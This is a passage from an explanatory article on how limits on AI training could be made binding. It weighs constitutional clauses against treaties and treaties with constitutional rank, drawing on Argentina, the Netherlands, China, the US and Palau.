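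Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, compares today's doubts about AI limits with earlier doubts about nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is weak support, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates only from 1968, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since. The better argument for urgency is that monitoring depends on AI needing rare chips and huge amounts of power, and Miotti expects better methods and smaller hardware to reduce those needs within years. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist and propose starting with transparency measures.

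### A treaty with constitutional rank

A treaty can bind other countries but is often easy to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and President George W. Bush took the United States out of a missile-defence treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A constitutional limit is harder to undo but applies only within one country, so each could make up for the other's weakness.

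| Form | Effect on training abroad | How a government gets out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in one constitution | None, apart from pressure through markets or exports | Amendment, reinterpretation or weak enforcement | Developers move |
| Treaty | Covers every member | Notice of withdrawal, often only months | One government can leave |
| Treaty with constitutional rank | Covers every member | Withdrawal, after the majority the constitution requires | Few of the countries that matter can offer it |

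Argentina has already combined treaties with constitutional entrenchment in human rights law. Since 1994 its constitution has given several human rights treaties constitutional rank, and the president can withdraw from them only with the approval of two thirds of all members of each house of Congress. Applying that model to AI is an analogy, but the legal mechanism would carry over directly. It would also answer part of Seip's criticism, since each country would accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on others.

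Entrenchment is least effective in the countries that matter most for AI. The American constitution is very hard to amend, though Congress found a partial substitute in 2023, when it barred the president from leaving NATO without Senate approval or an act of Congress. Britain's parliament cannot bind its successors. In China, a constitutional limit would give little assurance because the courts do not enforce the constitution against the party. The legislature removed the president's term limits from it in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. An American president could reasonably object to a promise that binds the United States far more tightly than China, so inspections would have to compensate for the weaker constraint on China.

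Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they must refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. They could therefore enforce a limit on AI against parliament if it were in such a treaty provision, but not if it were only in the constitution.

A country that feared acting alone could adopt a clause that takes effect only when named rivals have joined an AI treaty and lapses if the treaty ends. Palau's exemption for its Compact similarly lasts only as long as the agreement does. Drafters would have to keep the list of rivals short to avoid long delays. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, needs 44 named countries to ratify it and had still not come into force by 2025.
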